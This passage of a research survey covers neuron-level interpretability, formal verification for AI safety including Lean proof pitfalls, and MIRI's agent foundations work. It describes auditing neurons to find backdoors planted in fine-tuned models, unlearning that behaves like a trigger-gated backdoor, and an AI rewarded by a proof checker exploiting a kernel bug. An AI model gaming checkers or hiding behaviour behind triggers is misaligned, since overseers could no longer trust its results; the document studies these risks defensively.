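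To test what happens when a layer has too few neurons, the team also cut one layer of the network from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. 高 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition might have led one to expect ten incoherent mixtures instead.

This experiment is evidence against superposition in that layer, but it is a weak test of the hypothesis. In the toy networks, features overlap only when they are rare. Curves and circles appear in most photographs, so even a supporter of superposition could expect the network to merge them into broader categories. Rare facts in a language model, such as the name of a minor character in a novel, would be a better test.

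### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

For language models, Cammarata's central idea is *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the final neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things.

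This kind of mixture is informative, unlike the arbitrary packing in the toy networks, because the things that share a neuron are related. But an imaginative observer can find a connection between almost any set of things. Recursive generalisation is convincing when researchers have watched a neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did with the least readable neurons he could find in the original design of InceptionV1, but much weaker as an explanation thought of afterwards.

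Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a higher success rate than counting neurons would, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. If the two poles' results were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

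These numbers are imprecise, for reasons given in the essay. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations therefore increases the number of jobs counted. The checking software also made mistakes in the other direction. Because it looked only at earlier words, it recorded as unrelated some passages in which the Titanic neuron was predicting the word "boat". In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

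The 90% figure and the 1.7% figure from 2023 come from studies that used different models, tools and scoring rules, so the difference between them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports excitement and scepticism among other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because a person can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

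### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, came out on 10 November. It sets out three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless for explanation. They might rarely play an identifiable part in the model's computation, respond strongly to too many different things, or be impossible to describe well enough to predict. The researchers, who included Cammarata, tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

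This model is a *mixture of experts*. Many of its neurons are in separate groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, is active for every token.

For each token in the first test, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of the activity in those experts therefore matters little to the prediction, and a researcher can concentrate on strong activations. This also partly justifies setting aside the weak responses of the Trump and Titanic neurons.

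Next they asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped the activations that worked the same way, rather than judging whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. They call each group a *mode*. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

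Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and the researchers checked the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that had read the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. When these predictions replaced the real activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
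- A model wrote new text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third check is the most impressive, because a description that was vague, or that fitted old examples by luck, would not help much in writing text that breaks the record. The 95% figure is less impressive, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is much easier than telling it from a passage about Utah. But these tests do answer the main worry about recursive generalisation, since an explanation that only made sense in hindsight would not predict new activations.

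### What a neuron contributes

Both 2023 studies had judged neurons mainly by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic started from a neuron's effect, which is the fixed list of numbers w that it adds to the residual stream. They used a tool that translates w into words.

One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 contributes "John" to the model's output both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars. An automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

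In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This fits Cammarata's 90% but doesn't confirm it, because Shone and Dunlap counted cases and looked at effects, while Cammarata counted poles and looked mostly at causes. A neuron that adds "John" in response to ten unrelated causes has one effect, but predicting when it will fire requires knowing all ten causes.

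Shone and Dunlap also answered two older objections. Moving neurons' outputs to different layers showed that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had thought that the meaning of a model's internal values changed from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers could not be compared. The second objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is correct, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact.

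By the end of November, three faults in the old evidence were fairly clear. Feature visualisation had added misleading details to pictures of what neurons detect. InceptionV1's late layers were messy because of its design, so they were a poor guide to networks in general. And people who looked only at what activates a neuron missed cases in which different inputs lead to the same output. The second fault concerns one image network from 2014 and doesn't explain the low scores for language models. The case for single neurons in language models rests on better tools, newer models, and looking at neurons' effects.

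### Thresholds, texts and model size

How often neurons appear to have a single function still depends on what counts as one function. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in French and English could be counted as having one or two. Cammarata thinks such distinctions matter little, and that it matters more why two things share a neuron. That seems right for understanding how networks learn, but it is less reassuring for a safety inspector, because a response that makes sense as an offshoot of another can still be a surprise. Few people who knew that a neuron detects "diy" would guess that it also responds to "iy".

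The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most useful in situations nobody has seen before, and asks which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The objection about texts is a good one, because a job that a neuron does once in a million ordinary tokens hardly affects an average but could matter most in an attack. Goodfire's own study includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

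The most detailed criticism concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the study measured how few neurons could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for *dense* models, which have no experts and use all their neurons on every token.

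| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. At one description per second, a person would take more than three days to read the 286,000 descriptions for a single token.

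Goodfire's 7.8% also looks less striking because it excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left unchanged. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% if a single ranking covers all of them. The router may also make the result look stronger than it is. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to a narrow range of tokens largely because the router had already sent them similar ones. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

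The study casts doubt on the hope of explaining a large model completely by reading its neurons. It does not show that individual neurons are hard to understand, because it did not test descriptions of them. The doubt also does not extend to narrow questions. The grammar circuit needed only about 200 neurons because it had to account for one choice between two verbs, whereas the loss depends on everything the model does to predict a token.

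### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable neurons would also be compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models at or near full capacity probably have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression because every layer shares it. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting MLPs into their working parts, which found fewer active parts than neurons, so the parts would not need to overlap.

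This would reconcile much of the evidence, but one problem would remain even if neurons were clean. Neurons influence each other through the residual stream, where overlap can make two of them look connected when they are not. Turner and colleagues call these apparent connections *interference weights*. Such a weight can be large even between two components that are never active together, which wrongly suggests that the connection has a purpose. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, researchers therefore could not work out the program from the weights alone, and would have to run the model to see which connections it uses.

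### Neurons as safety tools

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They used either an AI agent or a simple search to choose neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. A detector built this way needs no training or labeled examples.

The neurons were generally better at finding harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same for SAEs. Neurons are therefore most useful for this job when nobody has labelled examples, perhaps because the harm is new. They did better at steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its activations), where adding a neuron's fixed list w worked about as well as adding directions that researchers had found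 by training.

Neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap find hidden behaviour in models. Developers often adapt a finished model with further training, called fine-tuning, which can introduce faults. Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare every neuron before and after. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults, such as a *backdoor*, a learned rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The comparison let them find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and build auditing methods that work from the weights. An SAE would first need a dictionary that fits both versions of the model, so the network's own neurons have an advantage for this task.

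The paper's last experiment tested methods of *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. Unlearning that carried over to new questions seemed to work like a backdoor triggered by hazardous material. Such a model scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, but anyone who finds a way around the trigger may still be able to retrieve the facts.

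## Formal verification for AI safety, 2017 to 2026

Interpretability tools can find a fault in an AI system, but they can't rule out others. A formal proof could, because it covers every input. In the 1970s, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that proofs about real software would fail, but some later succeeded, including those for seL4 and other verified systems. When safety researchers proposed using the same method on AI, critics objected that neural networks are too big for it, that no program can decide whether another is safe, and that nobody can describe the world precisely enough for a proof.

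How much these objections matter depends on what the proof is about.

| Subject of the proof | Example of a property | What researchers must describe exactly |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network | A collision-avoidance network never answers "clear" when another aircraft is about to hit | The network and a range of inputs |
| The software around it | A program that opens image files never crashes | The program, the processor and the operating system |
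| Effects in the world | An AI system that runs a power grid never causes a blackout | The grid, the weather and the customers |

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. Their inputs included the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder nearby, and their output was either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that the output is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs don't change the advice. Earlier specialised tools had verified only very small networks, such as ones with a single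 hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

The hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. If a verifier fixes each unit as active (passing on its number) or inactive (giving zero), the network becomes a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can then check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units with two states each have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

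A verifier can often rule out combinations of active and inactive units without trying them. For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output equal to the first minus the second. Suppose the verifier must check whether an input between 1 and 2 can produce an output below 0.5. The two units have four combinations of states, but x is positive, so the first unit must be active and the second inactive. The output is then x itself, which is at least 1, so no such input exists.

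Reluplex extends the simplex method to do this for whole networks:

1. It looks for a counterexample, such as an input that describes an imminent collision and gets the answer "clear of conflict".
2. It gives each hidden unit two variables, one for the number going into the ReLU and one for the number coming out, and lets them disagree for a while.
3. It repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a pair that disagrees, and corrects it.
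4. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem into two cases, with one unit active in the first and inactive in the second.
5. If all the variables fit together, it has found a counterexample. If no case can work, it has proved the property.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Encoding a logical formula as a network helps show why the problem is so hard. Each variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For a clause such as "A or B or not C", the network adds up s = A + B + (1 − C) and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that gives 1 for every clause and 0 for every such check is a solution to the formula. A verifier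 that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

This result is about the worst case, like the hardness result for the travelling salesman problem. In the experiments on the aircraft networks, Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

Verifiers have improved since then. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type often used for images, and other tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. These tools typically prove that no tiny change to one particular picture will alter its label. Language models are much larger, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verifiers can usefully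 handle.

In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also calls proofs completely irrelevant if they treat a network's numbers as exact, as Reluplex does, because computers round those numbers. That goes too far when a property holds by a wide margin, since rounding errors are tiny, but the warning is fair for close decisions.

Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem for language models, because someone must also state formally the property to be verified. "Close and on a collision course" is easy to express as inequalities about a few measurements, but nobody knows how to express "gives dangerous advice" as inequalities about tokens. Researchers can therefore prove useful things about small networks, such as controllers, whose inputs have a clear meaning, but almost nothing about the behaviour that worries people in a chatbot.

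### Why no checker works for every program

Some critics argue that verification must fail however good the tools become. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether it will harm people. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs as follows:

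1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which reads any program and its input and always says correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation and write a new program that runs the calculation and, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when the calculation stops.
4. The harm checker could therefore be used to find out whether any calculation stops. Turing proved that no program can do this, so there is no perfect harm checker.

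Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to harm and to any other property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

These theorems rule out a universal scanner that could judge any AI system, but not proofs about particular systems. Maurer had made the same point about halting in 1979. A regulator could allow only systems that come with a proof of safety. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, so the regulator would never have to answer the undecidable question. However, the regulator would have to reject some safe systems because nobody had found a proof for them.

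The theorems also depend on programs that may run forever. The aircraft networks do a fixed number of calculations and stop, so a verifier with enough time can always settle a question about their outputs. An AI agent that keeps acting and writing new programs is more like the programs in Turing's proof, though its developers can give it a time limit. Undecidability is therefore a weak reason to give up on verifying AI, and it matters more whether anyone can find proofs for useful systems.

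### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to get formal proofs of safety. Seventeen researchers wrote it, including Stuart Russell and one of the developers of Reluplex. They argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, evaluators had spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

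"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) proposes a system with three parts. For an AI that controls a power grid, the *world model* would be a mathematical description of how the grid responds to each instruction. The *safety specification* would define the acceptable outcomes, for example that no line ever carries more than its maximum load. The *verifier* would then prove that the AI's instructions meet the specification in the world model, or at least put a limit on the probability that they don't. The verifier can check the instructions instead of the network that produced them, so the AI can remain a black box and nobody has to prove things about billions of weights.

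Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to agree with the laws of physics. A separate scale for specifications puts hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 and a complete account of everything people might want in every situation at level 7.

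A guarantee is only as good as its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, an AI system that is proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

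### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson doubted that researchers could build good enough models for the most serious threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, quotes Dickson's view that guarantees would cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example was the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop its computer.

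Dickson also argued that a world model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. And even if a DNA synthesiser came with a valid proof, its buyer could not easily tell whether the machine matched the one described in the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds complained that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds was especially scathing about an earlier suggestion by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesisers should have to prove their products safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds thought such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

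The co-author's main answer is that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it covers everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, by including everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. Such a model also needs much less data about starting conditions.

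A second answer is to watch for errors while the system runs. If the grid behaves in a way the model ruled out, a monitor hands control to a simpler and more cautious backup system. The verifier then only has to prove, over and over, that for the next few steps the backup could still bring the grid back to safety, rather than prove that the AI will be safe for years. For the buyer of the DNA synthesiser, the co-author suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular machine, but admits that the buyer would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

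The co-author also applies overapproximation to viruses. Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating the whole body. The co-author suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, but admits that this would also block some useful gene therapies. A narrower question can make a proof easier, but it also changes what the proof guarantees, since a virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy crops.

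Overapproximation is a sound idea, and it answers the objection that models are never exact. But it still requires evidence that the model leaves nothing out, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt anyone could provide. Engineers can gather that evidence much more easily for an electrical grid than for a society. The co-author largely accepts this and recommends the approach for grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do, or for chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

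### ARIA changes its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, had been funding this approach since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had led the 2024 proposal. ARIA planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools for writing models and proofs. It cancelled the selection process close to the application deadline and gave its reasons in November 2025.

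In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the latest general-purpose models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear without its help. ARIA instead widened its work on proof tools, originally meant mainly for controlling physical systems, to cover software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from internet attacks.

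By May 2026 Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, was directing the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann puts the amount moved to the tools at £18 million and gives a further reason for changing course. The programme had originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann now thought timely international agreement was less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

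ARIA cancelled the specialised AI because it no longer seemed necessary, not because verification had been found not to work. The change of aim is a bigger concession, because a verified firewall makes it harder for an AI system to attack a power station but doesn't make the AI system itself safe.

The programme still aims to verify physical systems. Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests training AI to find a *certificate* instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number that keeps falling until the system settles. Maurer's proof that the sorting program stops used the same idea. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

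Formal verification of effects in the world remains reasonable to pursue for engineered systems that scientists understand well. Dalrymple and colleagues did not show how to get a guarantee for an AI system that interacts freely with people, and the programme's proponents no longer present that guarantee as its main aim.

### Claude and 123 open-source libraries

Formal verification suits software because researchers can describe a processor much more exactly than a society. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, reported that it had become practical to verify much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

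In this project, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs that code does not crash. *Fuzzing*, which Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses, feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, developers write a small entry point that passes the input to part of the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

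The proofs establish that the program will exit normally, without crashing, failing a check its developers wrote into it, or making a memory-safety error, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors to take over a computer. Claude worked on the compiled code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. In the process, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

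The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. At the rate of the seL4 proof, people would have needed about 18,000 person-years to write all 180 million lines. The comparison is rough, because a machine may use far more lines than an expert would for the same result, and because seL4's proof covers much more than the absence of crashes.

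The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so other parts of a library may still crash. It also doesn't show that the program does its job, so an image reader that turned every file into a black square would pass. The proofs are about a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that is less common than the x86 processors in most desktop computers and servers.

x86 is harder to model, but researchers have begun to verify programs for it too. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about everything a Linux process does while it runs one compiled x86 program. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Zellic and V12 used language models, with experts to guide them.

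### How to read "checked in Lean"

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models often make things up, but Kleppmann argued that this does no harm in a proof because the proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. The argument is good, but the checker doesn't protect people who misread what it has accepted.

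The most common danger is proving the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n at least 3. A few lines of Lean stating that no natural numbers satisfy the equation look correct but are false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would be noticed because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since Lean will accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, according to Xena. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries,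 so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Even an expert may struggle to check a long statement. The company Axiom has produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Confirming that its Lean statement means what it should requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had done so carefully. The proof provides some reassurance, because a careless mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

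Proofs about software can also rest on hidden assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude describe some of the company's software in Lean and look for faults, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that such a proof covers only the description. If Claude had described a step incorrectly, the proof could be valid and the software still wrong. The proofs about the 123 libraries avoid that problem by using the compiled code itself, but they still assume that the model of the processor is right. Lean also lets authors add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so a careful reader checks which axioms a theorem depends on.

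Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small central program that checks every proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, including a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

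An accidental mistake in a proof is very unlikely to exploit a bug like this. The risk is greater with an AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work, because exploiting such a bug would earn the reward. Running a second, independent checker helps, and one called nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers. AI can also help developers find such bugs. According to Lean's September 2026 release notes, AI testing had found three more, all of which the developers had fixed.

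Language models have removed much of the labour that had limited software verification to a few small systems such as seL4. Wrong specifications are now a greater danger than invalid proofs. Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine specifications, for example by showing them unexpected cases a specification would allow.

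## Directions that stayed abandoned or returned only in part

Formal verification, neural networks and the study of single neurons all revived after influential critics had dismissed them. These cases don't show that critics are usually wrong, because people write histories of revivals and seldom of ideas that never recovered. The case against many saliency maps, for instance, has largely held up, and few people will ever write a history of it.

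### How ten revivals can fit two error rates

Suppose two research fields have each revived ten directions. The table sorts all their directions by whether researchers dropped them and whether they could have worked. The numbers are invented.

| | Workable | Unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 10 in each field | 190 in field A, 10 in field B |
| Kept | 40 in each field | 60 in each field |

If researchers dropped 200 directions in field A and 20 in field B, and were wrong about 10 in each, their error rates were 5% and 50%. A critic's opinion that a direction is unworkable therefore deserves far more trust in field A, but a list of revivals looks the same for both fields because it leaves out the directions that were rightly dropped.

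Both fields also dropped 10 of their 50 workable directions, or 20%. A list of revivals can therefore show that fields sometimes lose good ideas by dismissing them, but it can't show how likely the next dismissal is to be wrong. It can also make critics look more accurate than they are. If researchers revive only half of the workable directions they have dropped, a list of ten revivals means there were twenty mistaken dismissals.

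A fairer sample would start with a list of directions written before anyone knew how they would turn out. MIRI, the Berkeley institute whose researchers criticised assistance games, published such a list in its research agenda for *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

### What agent foundations tried to prove

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Its researchers thought that people who couldn't describe a reliable agent even in theory would struggle to build one in practice. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the problem into six parts:

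- **World-models:** how an agent can reason about a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it.
- **Decision theory:** what an agent should choose when, for example, others can predict its choice by reading its code.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how confident an agent should be in a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove or refute.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.
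- **Error tolerance:** how to design an agent that lets people correct their mistakes in building it.
- **Value specification:** how to give an agent the right goal.

The clearest success was in logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who is 10% sure that a distant digit of π is 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI presented *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and proved that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

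This guarantee forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose the price of "this digit is 7" stayed at 20 cents for digits too distant to calculate in time. If no efficient method can find a pattern in the digits, a trader who kept selling tickets would pay out $1 about one time in ten and gain 10 cents per ticket on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which the guarantee rules out, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

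Logical induction made a philosophical question precise and answered it. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, its guarantees concern the long run, and it doesn't provide a way to train a safe AI system. Most of the practical progress on value specification came from RLHF, which other groups developed.

### MIRI changes course in 2020 and 2024

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares admitted that a major project had "largely failed". The project began in 2017 and sought a basis for AI that didn't rely on the usual way of training neural networks and would be easier to align. It involved more engineering than MIRI's agent foundations research, which was separate. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't determine why it failed either.

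The same update described two pieces of foundational work as MIRI's most interesting public research that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the reasoner's hypotheses may all be false.

Four years later, at the end of June 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* had reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt advanced AI development, and that its top priority was now policy and public communication. According to *MIRI updates*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that its work would yield significant results soon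 enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski, one of the researchers, reported that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding.

MIRI dropped the team because it forecast too little time for the research to succeed, which leaves open whether the research could succeed with more. A reader of *MIRI updates* therefore asked why an institute that wanted a pause in AI development would stop funding work that could use the extra time. Someone replying from MIRI's side was glad that the work existed but said that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

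Others made the more basic objection that agent foundations had never connected its idealised agents to real AI systems. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024. Relying too much on theoretical argument was among the mistakes they most often said the field had made. This is weak evidence against agent foundations specifically, because the interviewer chose the sample partly for convenience and nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

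### Who continues the work

The field is small but still active. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that Kosoy's research programme has the equivalent of three full-time staff, and that one to ten people work on how an agent can modify itself without losing its goals. Its estimate for sparse autoencoders and related methods is 50 to 100 people. *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 people. The organiser, Iliad, also offers a three-month fellowship in mathematics for alignment, according to *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*.

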